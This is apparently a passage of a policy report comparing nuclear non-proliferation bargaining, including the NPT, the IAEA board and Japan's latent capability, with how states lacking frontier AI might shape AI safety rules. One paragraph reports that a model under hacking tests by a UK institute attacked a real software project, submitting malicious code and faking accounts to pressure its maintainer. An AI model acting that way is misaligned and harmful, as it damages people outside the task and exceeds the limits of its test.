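Countries without nuclear weapons also helped negotiate the NPT. The treaty came out of an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, and fourteen of the members, including Canada, Sweden, Mexico and Nigeria, had no nuclear weapons. Some of those fourteen got Article VI into the treaty.

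Other parts of Britain's standing did not come from the bomb. Britain received its permanent seat on the UN Security Council in 1945, seven years before its first nuclear test. In 1956, when it already had nuclear weapons, it had to abandon its invasion of Egypt when the United States withheld financial support. Its nuclear force also came to depend on the United States, and after Washington cancelled the Skybolt missile in 1962, Macmillan had to ask Kennedy for the submarine-launched Polaris. Britain would have been a major American ally even without the bomb, so it is hard to say how much influence over arms control it would have lost by taking the advice Bevan rejected. It probably would have lost some, mainly in the 1963 talks and in its access to American weapons secrets.

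One country's history can't settle whether nuclear weapons raise diplomatic standing in general. In *Bargaining, Nuclear Proliferation, and Interstate Disputes*, Gartzke and Jo (2009) found that nuclear weapons raise a country's diplomatic status without much affecting how often it gets into armed disputes. Their statistical analysis used data on relations between pairs of states, and one of their measures of status was whether other countries gave a state diplomatic recognition.

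The key estimate, the coefficient linking nuclear weapons to recognition, was 0.168 with a standard error of 0.033, according to the open-science group FORRT's record of attempts to check the paper. That is about five standard errors above zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Another team reran the original data and code in 2020 and got exactly the same number, which rules out a slip in the calculation but doesn't establish whether the data measure the right thing.

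Embassies only partly measure a country's influence over safety rules, because a country can have them everywhere and still fail to get a clause into a treaty. It is also uncertain which causes which, since countries that already matter to many others are more likely to want a bomb and be able to afford one. Statistical adjustments can reduce that problem but can't remove it when so few countries have ever had nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Jo's result makes it harder to argue that the bomb brings no standing at all, but they did not measure influence over arms-control rules, where Ireland and South Africa did better than their arsenals would suggest.

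### Seats for the technically advanced

The IAEA gives unarmed states a more dependable say. A 35-member Board of Governors oversees its inspections. Under the agency's statute, the outgoing board each year designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium. It then adds the most advanced member from each of eight world regions not represented among the ten. All the agency's members elect another 22 states in rotation.

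A country can qualify for a designated seat on the IAEA Board of Governors through its nuclear technology, without having nuclear weapons. Canada, Germany and Japan regularly hold such seats, and each has one vote, the same as the United States. No member has a veto. Board members also have some power over the NPT itself, because Article VIII requires every party on the board and all five nuclear-weapon states to approve any amendment. While on the board, Canada could therefore block an amendment just as Russia could. The parties have never amended the treaty, so this power is untested.

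But the board mostly supervises countries that have given up the bomb. It has found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, but it has no authority over the size of the American arsenal. Seats on the board also depend on politics as well as technology. In 1977 the board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt in protest at apartheid, even though South Africa had the more advanced nuclear industry.

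Countries get these seats for building reactors and mining uranium, not for refusing to build weapons. A country without reactors or uranium mines must wait its turn in the rotation. The closest equivalent in AI would be a board that reserved seats for states with advanced chip factories, research institutes or testing laboratories, whether or not they had a frontier developer.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

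Some proposals for AI borrow from this system. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to check that countries regulate frontier developers properly. Under a second agreement, only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips. Access to chips would be the reward for accepting inspection, as access to civil nuclear technology is under Article IV.

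The nuclear comparison works best for supply. Training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and a steady flow of chips, and many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies. By Belfield's count, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has more manufacturers, from 6 to 59. He thought in 2024 that AI regulators could concentrate on five to ten large companies. A country that is home to one of the chip suppliers would have a strong claim to a say over safety rules, whether or not it chose to build models.

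Other parts of the nuclear bargain are harder to copy. Governments own nuclear weapons, so a government that signs a treaty can order its laboratories to comply. Most frontier AI is built by companies, which can't sign treaties. States without frontier developers would have to persuade the US and Chinese governments to restrain companies they increasingly rely on. A company that refuses to build would have even less standing than those states, since the NPT gives rights only to states.

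Countries that could have built nuclear weapons also had something to bargain with. The United States and the Soviet Union badly wanted countries such as West Germany and Sweden to stay without them, and offered civil nuclear technology and promises of disarmament to get them to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Few governments today are close enough to building frontier AI for anyone to offer them something in return for refusing. A leading AI company would be glad to see a competitor withdraw, but would have no reason to offer anything if the competitor was going to leave anyway.

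States that renounced nuclear weapons also gave up less than an AI company that renounces frontier models would. They kept their nuclear power stations, and several American allies kept the protection of American nuclear weapons. The company would give up what may be its main product, and it would have no separate civil version to sell, because the same model can write software for a bank and look for ways to break into one.

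The NPT's dividing line has never needed revision, because an explosion is easy to date. No comparable event marks when a developer acquires dangerous AI. Belfield points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, so regulators use computing power as a stand-in for its abilities, as California's law does. He expects their thresholds to rise, but a developer that reached the same abilities with less computing power would fall below them. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms reduced the need for computing power, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

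Giving up frontier AI would also be harder to prove than giving up nuclear weapons. When South Africa gave up its weapons, inspectors could compare the uranium it declared with the amount its plant should have produced. Inspectors could check that an AI company had switched its data centres to other work, but a trained model is a set of computer files, and they could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

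## Whether unused capability buys a say: Japan

Japan has never built a nuclear weapon, but it has kept most of what it would need to make one. Political scientists call this nuclear latency, and some think it gives a country part of the influence that a bomb would. If they are right, an actor could refuse to build something dangerous, remain able to build it, and bargain with that ability. Japan is a good test case because its nuclear industry is large and many American records of the bargaining are now public.

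### What Japan has

The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is getting the material for it. Spent reactor fuel contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate for new fuel or weapons. An enrichment plant concentrates the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, also for fuel or weapons. Japan is now dismantling its first reprocessing plant, a pilot facility at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo. A much larger one at Rokkasho is still under construction, according to the Japanese Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan*. Rokkasho also has an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel.

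Japan separated no plutonium in 2025, but it still owns 44.4 tonnes separated earlier, according to the Cabinet Office's *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026). Of that, 34.5 tonnes are in Britain and France, which reprocessed fuel for Japanese power companies, and 9.9 tonnes are in Japan. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for one bomb, so the domestic stock could be enough for more than 1,200 bombs. IAEA inspectors found no sign in 2025 that Japan had diverted any plutonium.

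An American arms control official told a Japanese diplomat in February 1977 that plutonium from power stations could be used in weapons, according to The Japan Times' *Spent fuel good enough for bomb, U.S. told Japan in 1977* (2013). Such plutonium is not ideal for weapons, and people once commonly believed it was useless for them.

Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, thinks a country with enrichment or reprocessing plants may be only a few months from a bomb. As vice-president, Joe Biden told Xi Jinping that Japan could build one "virtually overnight", but he was trying to get China to restrain North Korea. The newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* reported in 2006 that an internal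 government study estimated that a prototype of a small warhead would take three to five years. A single crude device would take much less time than a warhead that fits on a missile. In either case, Japan would be working under IAEA inspection.

### A promise with some room in it

In 1967 the government of Eisaku Sato announced three non-nuclear principles: Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or let anyone bring them into the country. Parliament endorsed them in 1971. The principles are policy, not law, but Japan is also a member of the NPT, which forbids it to make or acquire a bomb.

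In September 1969, a planning committee in Japan's foreign ministry recommended in an internal foreign policy paper that Japan stay without nuclear weapons for the time being, but always keep the economic and technical potential to make them and let nobody interfere with that potential. *Mainichi Shimbun* revealed the paper in 1994, and the ministry released it in 2010. The paper was advice from officials, not a cabinet decision, and Japan had other reasons to want nuclear plants because it had almost no oil.

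Scholars disagree about whether Japan has a strategy of nuclear hedging. Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) defines hedging as keeping, or at least appearing to keep, a realistic option to get nuclear weapons within weeks to a few years. Samuels and Schoff apply his concept to Japan. Hughes (2008) agrees that Japanese leaders have made sure no law seriously blocks the way to a bomb, but finds that they have not pursued hedging as a strategy.

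The principles have come under more pressure in the past year than in decades. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi declined to tell parliament whether a revised national security strategy would keep them. A month later an unnamed official in her office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. In June 2026 her junior coalition partner, the Japan Innovation Party, called for a "realistic review" of the ban on bringing nuclear weapons into the country. Xinhua's *Japan PM's Office pressed JIP to go further in calling for review* (2026) cites a later *Mainichi* report that the prime minister's office had urged the party to go further. Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026) reports that in October Takaichi told parliament the government was still upholding the principles, but that their wording in the new security documents,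 due by the end of the year, was open to discussion.

Xinhua, China's state news agency, has an interest in making Japan look dangerous, but it took these details from Japanese newspapers. Most of the argument concerns American weapons, not Japanese ones. The United States is developing a nuclear-armed cruise missile for its submarines, which it expects to deploy after 2032, and submarines carrying it might want to call at Japanese ports. Japan has already relaxed its ban on bringing in nuclear weapons once, in a secret Cold War agreement that let American ships carrying them call at its ports under certain conditions. Changing the ban would not affect Japan's own plutonium, but *Revising the Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (Lu, 2026), a column for Xinhua, treats it as the easiest first step towards a Japanese bomb. Other countries read more into a prime minister's choice of words when the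 stock of plutonium is larger.

### The Tokai plant in 1977

Japan's hardest nuclear bargaining with Washington was over permission to use the Tokai reprocessing plant. By early 1977 Japan had spent about $200 million on the plant and was almost ready to start it. But the fuel came from the United States, and under an agreement between the two countries, Japan could not reprocess it until both governments agreed that safeguards at the plant would work. The new president, Jimmy Carter, wanted to stop the spread of plutonium. Within two weeks of his inauguration, his vice-president, Walter Mondale, was in Tokyo calling reprocessing plants "simply bomb factories". Costello (2003), in *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, reconstructs the dispute from declassified papers.

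Japan sent a special envoy, Ryukichi Imai, to Washington in March. He argued that only the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Japan could justify reprocessing their own fuel. He added that Japan had joined the NPT for the civil nuclear benefits the treaty promised, which Washington now seemed about to deny, and had developed Tokai with American encouragement. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda publicly called the question a matter of life and death.

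The Americans hoped Japan would accept coprocessing, which keeps the plutonium mixed with uranium so that the plant never produces pure plutonium. In June and July a joint team of experts compared fourteen ways of running Tokai and estimated that the alternatives could cost Japan between $240 million and $2.2 billion. The safety benefit was also doubtful. American nuclear regulators warned in August that a country with a suitable plant could separate the plutonium from the mixture, possibly within days.

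On 12 July the new American ambassador, Mike Mansfield, cabled that a prolonged dispute would do severe and lasting damage to relations. Carter wrote on the telegram that he would personally speed up a compromise. Less than three weeks later, *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* (Smith, Holbrooke and Nye, 1977) recommended letting Tokai run as designed on about 70 tons of fuel, provided that Japan then carried out a major coprocessing experiment.

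Japan got better terms than that. It could process up to 99 tons, according to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and the two governments put off the decision on coprocessing for two years. In return, Japan postponed a plant that would have turned the plutonium into reactor fuel and agreed that using plutonium commercially in ordinary reactors would be premature.

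The arrangement was supposed to be temporary, but Washington kept extending it. In January 1981 the State Department (1981) told its embassy about an interim deal for another 50 tons, on condition that Japan took no steps towards a new reprocessing plant before June. Under a new nuclear cooperation agreement that took effect in July 1988, the United States gave Japan thirty years' advance consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, so Japan no longer had to ask each time. The agreement has continued since 2018, though either side can end it with six months' notice.

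### Why Japan got its way

The American options paper contains no sign that Japan threatened to build a bomb, so this was not clearly a success for latent capability. Smith and colleagues recorded three arguments from Japanese negotiators: their country's extreme dependence on imported energy, its commitment to peaceful use, and the unfairness of stricter treatment than Western Europe received. The negotiators may have hinted at weapons without anyone writing it down. Still, Tokai's ability to produce bomb material was Washington's main reason for wanting to refuse.

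The alliance explains more. Mansfield's case to Carter was about relations with Japan, and Takeda (2010) treats the talks as an example of two allies settling a quarrel so they could cooperate on other things. Japan also had the second-largest economy in the capitalist world, and Carter had come to office wanting closer ties with Japan. Japanese diplomats used these advantages well. Fukuda raised Tokai with the president twice, and Japan's complaint about discrimination was hard to answer because the Americans were not asking the Europeans to adopt coprocessing. Imai's point about the NPT also had force, which came from Japan's promise not to build weapons rather than its ability to build them.

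Capability helped Japan in a more ordinary way, because it is much harder to ask a friendly government to abandon a finished plant than to ask it not to start one. When Smith and colleagues looked for reasons to make an exception for Tokai, one they found was that the plant already existed.

South Korea was also an American ally with little energy of its own, and it got much worse terms. In the early 1970s it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France while secretly working on a bomb. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) describes the aim as preventing the withdrawal of American troops. Washington pressed Seoul hard, and South Korea dropped the plant in January 1976, more than a year and a half before the Americans gave way over Tokai. Its 2015 agreement with the United States allowed some research on spent fuel but gave no general permission to reprocess it. Washington did not say it would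 support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea until November 2025.

Japan and South Korea differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of latency. Japan had a finished plant, an economy more than ten times larger, and no known weapons programme. South Korea depended on American soldiers to deter an invasion. Still, the contrast suggests that a country gains little by trying to acquire the capability once its protector suspects it wants the bomb.

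### What researchers have found about latency

In *Almost nuclear* (2015), Fuhrmann and Tkach listed the 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants they could find from 1939 to 2012. Thirty-one countries had built at least one, and ten of those went on to get nuclear weapons. They then added latency to Gartzke and Jo's statistical model of armed disputes from 1945 to 2000. A country with such a plant but no bomb was nearly 40 percent less likely to be the target of a dispute in a given year. Fuhrmann and Tkach described this as preliminary evidence of a correlation.

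Mehta and Whitlark reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2017. They studied violent disputes and bargaining outcomes, and found that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Latent states were no safer from attack and were more likely to face American sanctions. The two studies counted different kinds of dispute, and results that depend so much on that choice are a weak basis for predicting what any one country would gain.

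Fuhrmann has since argued that the effect depends on a country's intentions as well as its plants. Using 20 case studies and new statistical tests, he finds that countries with the technology and a restrained programme have fewer crises and host more American troops. But cause and effect are hard to separate. In *Hedging Our Bets*, Whitlark and Mehta (2019) found that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity lead countries to acquire latency. A rich ally with a dangerous neighbour would probably host American troops whether or not it had a reprocessing plant.

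Volpe's argument is about getting concessions rather than avoiding attack. A country that uses the prospect of a bomb as a bargaining chip has to convince the other side that it will build one if it gets nothing and won't if it gets what it wants. The threat isn't believable if the country has too little technology, but if it has too much, the other side suspects it will build the bomb anyway. Volpe therefore expects leverage to peak at a middle level of technology, around the ability to produce bomb material. Fuhrmann agrees that reassurance matters but thinks being technically closer to a bomb is better for deterrence.

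Volpe writes that Japanese officials pressed Washington to return Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since 1945, by threatening to keep their civil nuclear programme unrestricted. President Nixon agreed in November 1969 to give the islands back, and Japan signed the NPT three months later. The timing fits Volpe's account, but Japan had only laboratory-scale reprocessing then, so its leverage was mainly its signature on the treaty. Washington also feared that continued occupation would endanger its bases and the alliance. Prime Minister Sato made a concession too, secretly agreeing that American nuclear weapons could return to Okinawa in an emergency.

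This kind of leverage also disappears if the other side no longer minds the threat being carried out. Donald Trump has in the past endorsed the idea of a Japanese bomb, and Fuhrmann points out that if that became American policy, Japan could get nothing from Washington by threatening to build one.

### Concessions from an ally, and a say over rules

Okinawa and Tokai were concessions to Japan alone. Neither shows that Japan gained a say over the rules that nuclear-armed states follow, and the statistical studies measure disputes, sanctions and troop deployments, not the content of treaties. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, Fuhrmann (2026) adds that a threat to build a bomb is believable only when the stakes are high, which helps explain the lack of evidence for influence over rules. A government might build a bomb because it feared invasion, but it would hardly do so because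 it disliked a clause on inspections.

Tokai weakened a safety norm. Carter wanted countries to stop separating plutonium, and his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him that Tokai was bound to look like an exception. Smith and colleagues worried that Brazil, Pakistan or India would ask for the same treatment. If Carter was right about the danger, Japan used its influence to make the world slightly less safe.

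Japan's plutonium stock has also brought it under pressure. In July 2018 the country's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a policy of reducing the stock, and Reuters reported that pressure from China and the United States had played a part, according to the National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang*.

Japan had its clearest say over a rule in the negotiations on common guidelines for managing plutonium, which nine countries with civil nuclear industries began in February 1994. Five of them had nuclear weapons; Japan, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland did not. Under the guidelines, agreed in 1997, governments report their civil plutonium stocks to the IAEA every year, and Japan publishes more detail than required. The guidelines are voluntary, and the Cabinet Office's table of national holdings for 2024 lists China's as unreported. Japan had a place in the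 talks because it handled plutonium, much as technically advanced countries get seats on the IAEA board. Refusing to build bombs did not reduce its say there, but refusing to reprocess fuel might have kept it out.

### What the AI equivalent would be

A country or company with latent capability in AI would have the chips, data centres, electricity and people to train a frontier model, but would use them for something else, such as renting computers to scientists. Control over the machines that make chips is a different kind of asset, because whoever has it can withhold the machines from builders even without being able to build a model itself.

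This capability would not last as plutonium does. In March 2026 the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) attributed a loss of about 0.05 tonnes of plutonium, roughly a thousandth of the stock, to radioactive decay. Old plutonium could also still be used in a bomb, while unused AI capability would fall behind as the frontier advances. To illustrate, if the computing power behind the largest training runs tripled every year, a data centre that could handle a whole frontier run today could handle a third of one next year and a ninth the year after. Its staff would fall behind too, since companies keep many of their methods secret and people learn them by training the newest models.

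However, the decay is only relative to the leaders. Better methods let the same chips do more each year, so an idle data centre gets closer to being able to train a model with any given dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A latent developer would therefore lose its ability to compete much sooner than its ability to do harm.

The threat to join the race also carries less weight when developers can catch up quickly. In May 2026, the LessWrong commenter estimated that less trustworthy companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, though the leaders' unreleased models may make the true gap larger. If several developers are already that close, the leaders have little reason to make concessions to keep one more out. In 1969, by contrast, the world had five declared nuclear powers, and Washington badly wanted to avoid a sixth.

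Secrecy also makes it harder for an AI company to reassure its rivals. Japan can reassure its neighbours because inspectors account for its plutonium almost to the kilogram. Nobody keeps comparable accounts of what data centres are doing, and rivals who suspected a company of secretly training a frontier model would have no reason to reward its restraint. Fuhrmann calls one form of latent deterrence "deterrence by doubt", in which an adversary holds back because a country might already have a bomb. Among AI developers, that kind of doubt seems more likely to make rivals speed up.

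Unused capability gives an actor leverage only if others believe it might build frontier AI after all. An actor that refuses on principle, because frontier AI could kill everyone, cannot easily threaten to build it over a disagreement about safety testing. If the threat is believable, the refusal looks like a bargaining position, and the actor loses the credibility that comes from having given something up. A company or researcher whose influence depends on moral seriousness probably can't live with that ambiguity, though a hedging government can.

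The plutonium guidelines are a more promising precedent than the threats. If governments wanted owners of large data centres to report how the centres are used, they would need advice from people who run them, including owners that train no frontier models. Those owners could offer to publish their own records first.

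## Whether states without frontier AI shape its rules

Hardly any government outside the United States and China could build frontier AI, and none of those that could appears to have a policy of refusing because it is too dangerous. This differs from the case of nuclear weapons, which Japan could have built but chose not to.

The states most likely to shape the rules without having frontier AI are trying to get closer to the frontier. South Korea's plan for home-grown foundation models includes a fund of 100 trillion won, about $70 billion, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026). Japan has sought AI partners elsewhere in Asia because it fears foreign restrictions on software, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan courts India, Malaysia to escape US-China AI duopoly* (2026).

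Some campaigners have come closer than any government to rejecting frontier AI on principle. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht complains that safety advocates have hesitated to support European data centres and frontier models because these might add another competitor to the race. European governments have not adopted that reasoning.

The record of these states can show how much say a large market, technical expertise or a scarce input gives a state that builds no frontier AI. A state that refused to build it would have to rely on the same assets.

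### Access to the European market

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to developers of models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

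Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model and to fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with annual turnover of $40 billion, the fine could reach $1.2 billion. California's Senate Bill 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how developers can comply. Developers who follow its safety chapter write a risk framework, send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before selling it, and in many cases bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, which still applies to Meta.

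The code's effect is harder to determine. Most of the large signatories had already published safety frameworks, partly because of governments without frontier developers. Britain and South Korea hosted a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in early February 2025, just before the Paris summit or as it opened, although xAI's was only a draft.

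That timing is the best evidence that states without frontier AI have changed what its builders do. As hosts, Britain and South Korea got a public promise with a deadline from companies that had not followed Anthropic's example in the previous eight months, though some of those companies might have adopted the practice eventually anyway.

Under the code, companies also report to a regulator, but outsiders rarely see these reports, so they can't easily tell whether a company has changed its testing. Tran also criticises the Act's confidentiality article, which limits disclosure to what is "strictly necessary" but doesn't define the phrase, so companies can invoke trade secrets to delay enforcement.

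Leicht thinks the safety chapter implements the Act very effectively, but doubts that it achieves enough beyond California's law to justify the effort. On paper, the European rules are much stronger because they cover more models and carry much larger fines. His better objection is that a developer that finds a rule too burdensome can ask the US government for help, and the EU may then decide not to enforce the rule.

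A dispute under another European law shows that the Commission will fine an American technology company and that Washington will retaliate. In December 2025 the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. Less than three weeks later, the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the law. A billion-dollar fine on a leading AI developer would probably bring a harsher response, such as tariffs.

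The EU has also retreated on parts of the AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The US government had complained about European technology rules all year, but some of the pressure came from Europe. In July more than forty European companies, including Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, had asked for a two-year pause. Worry about competitiveness dates back to at least 2022, when half of the AI start-ups in a survey cited by Tran expected the Act to slow innovation and 16 percent were considering giving up AI or moving abroad. Companies have a reason to exaggerate such plans, but the fear of losing these companies still affected the politics.

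The proposed delay applied mostly to rules on how European businesses use AI. It did not cover the main duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier developers and had already taken effect. The EU has had the power to enforce those duties for only four months, so its willingness to use that power against a major developer is untested.

The European market also gives the EU less leverage over a model that its developer doesn't sell there. This became a practical problem in 2026 because Anthropic offered the Mythos series, its strongest models for finding and exploiting software flaws, only to approved organisations.

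### Who got to test Mythos

Britain has relied on expertise. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023 within the science ministry, says it wants to influence how developers build AI and to inform governments. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that leading developers have let AISI test their models before release, but only voluntarily, and that Bloomberg calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

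AISI's access to models has produced knowledge that the developers didn't supply. In July 2026, the institute was testing models' hacking abilities when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. AISI (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model was no less likely to attack after being told that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. Anthropic did its own analysis of the model's behaviour. The institute says no harm resulted, but its test had let the model reach people outside the test, and it has since tightened its security.

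Publishing a finding like this gives Britain some influence over what other governments and developers worry about, but it can't make Anthropic change the model or hand over the next one. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, notes that this had never happened with an Anthropic model before, and that comparable American organisations got access.

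The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. An official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies". Washington also said it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before its partners received models that could attack them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

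The White House reversed the request within three weeks, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, describes this as a big win for Britain, which was preparing to call for international regulation. British lobbying may have helped, but American policy was already shifting. Two days earlier, President Trump's new AI task force had said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain regained its access, which still depends on the consent of the developers and Washington.

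The EU waited longer for Mythos 5. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received the model in September, three months after Anthropic gave it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Brussels had by then been negotiating for five months and that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic had promised access to Mythos 5 in June, but that Mythos 5.1 remained closed to the EU. Anthropic announced that only a set of American organisations could use the newer version, which excluded every foreign government at launch.

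Britain was therefore testing Mythos 5 at least six weeks before the EU, although the EU has a far larger market and a law on frontier models. That suggests a team of respected testers can help a government get access to a model even when a large market isn't enough. The comparison is rough because ENISA wanted the model mainly to find weaknesses in European systems, and Anthropic may see less benefit in that than in having specialists look for dangerous behaviour.

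Anthropic was not free to decide on its own either. In June, the US government forced it to withdraw its newest models, then two weeks later let it give Mythos 5 to "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). By July, the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026). In this case, the government's legal authority over the developers mattered more than their ability to build the models.

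Expertise also has to keep up with the models. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network the British institute had built for such tests. When the newest models pass a test at the first attempt, the test can show that they are dangerous but not how much more dangerous the next ones are.

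A government that loses access to closed models can still test open-weight ones, which anyone can download. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government could therefore learn roughly what frontier models can do, about half a year late, without anyone's permission. That is soon enough to help it write a law but too late to influence the release of a particular closed model, and tests on open-weight models reveal little about how that closed model behaves.

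### Lithography machines and other bottlenecks

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, including those that train frontier models. The Dutch government controls exports of these machines and has never let ASML ship one to China. In 2023 it also began requiring licences for some less advanced machines. It acted largely at the urging of the United States, to keep military technology from China. The restrictions slowed Chinese developers but did not require any developer to make its models safer.

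No government appears to have used a chip bottleneck to demand a safety rule for frontier AI. If the Netherlands tried this on American developers, it would have to threaten to withhold chipmaking machines from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the chips those developers train on. TSMC could keep using the machines it already had, so the developers would feel the effects slowly.

Washington could respond much faster. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the United States could stop production by blocking their export. The Netherlands also depends on the United States for its defence. Leicht concludes that middle powers in the chip supply chain have leverage but that using it would be "economically suicidal".

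A much smaller dispute with China shows how quickly retaliation can work. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple, cheap chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers in several countries warned that they would soon run out of chips. The Dutch suspended the order after seven weeks.

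Using a bottleneck also gives customers a reason to find an alternative. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. ASML's machines would take far longer to replace than chemicals, so a Dutch threat to withhold them would remain credible for years, but carrying it out would persuade the United States to pay for a rival.

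States with scarce assets have won commercial concessions from the United States. South Korea makes more than 60 percent of the world's memory chips, and according to Tran, it obtained exemptions from American export controls so that Samsung and SK Hynix could keep equipping their factories in China. But the exemptions depended on Washington's goodwill, and in August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would end them. The United Arab Emirates used its money and energy resources to get American chip rules changed. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* calls this the only semi-public feat of serious AI diplomacy by a middle power at the time.

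These states may have won no safety rules partly because they didn't ask for any. Leicht points out that most governments barely reacted when the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, even though the tiers threatened their plans. A government that doesn't bargain hard over its supply of chips is unlikely to bargain over how OpenAI tests its models. Their failure to win safety rules is therefore weaker evidence that they lack leverage than it seems.

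### Should middle powers try?

Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He argues that foreign regulation works best when few politicians pay attention, because officials can then agree on technical rules and companies get used to complying before anyone objects. He thinks the EU's data protection law succeeded this way. AI is now too prominent for this approach, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules that bind American companies.

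Leicht has less hope for the United Nations. Campaigners who want governments to agree on "red lines" for AI say that a text written now would be ready if public concern grew. He replies that no American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy. Two campaign groups, Conjecture and ControlAI, have described what serious pressure would require, including a threat by middle powers to sabotage critical digital infrastructure. Leicht admires their honesty, but he expects a coalition of middle powers to fail because each member could gain by leaving it.

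He also thinks the attempt does harm. American opponents of regulation can dismiss a safety rule as "European-style". Middle-power governments come to distrust advisers who want them to use scarce leverage on a global cause, and then ignore the same advisers on matters those governments could influence.

Leicht thinks safety advocates should help these countries prepare for AI that others build. Criminals may attack rich countries whose governments have been slow to set up defences, and workers may lose jobs to American AI companies that their own governments can't easily tax. *The Race Worth Winning*, which Leicht wrote with Dean Ball for the Carnegie Endowment, similarly argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Following this advice could make people safer without changing any rules for AI builders.

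Others see more room for influence. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, accepts that dependence on American and Chinese technology is unavoidable. It recommends that a country specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two powers, pool its sovereignty with other countries, or use AI from several countries so that no single supplier can cut it off.

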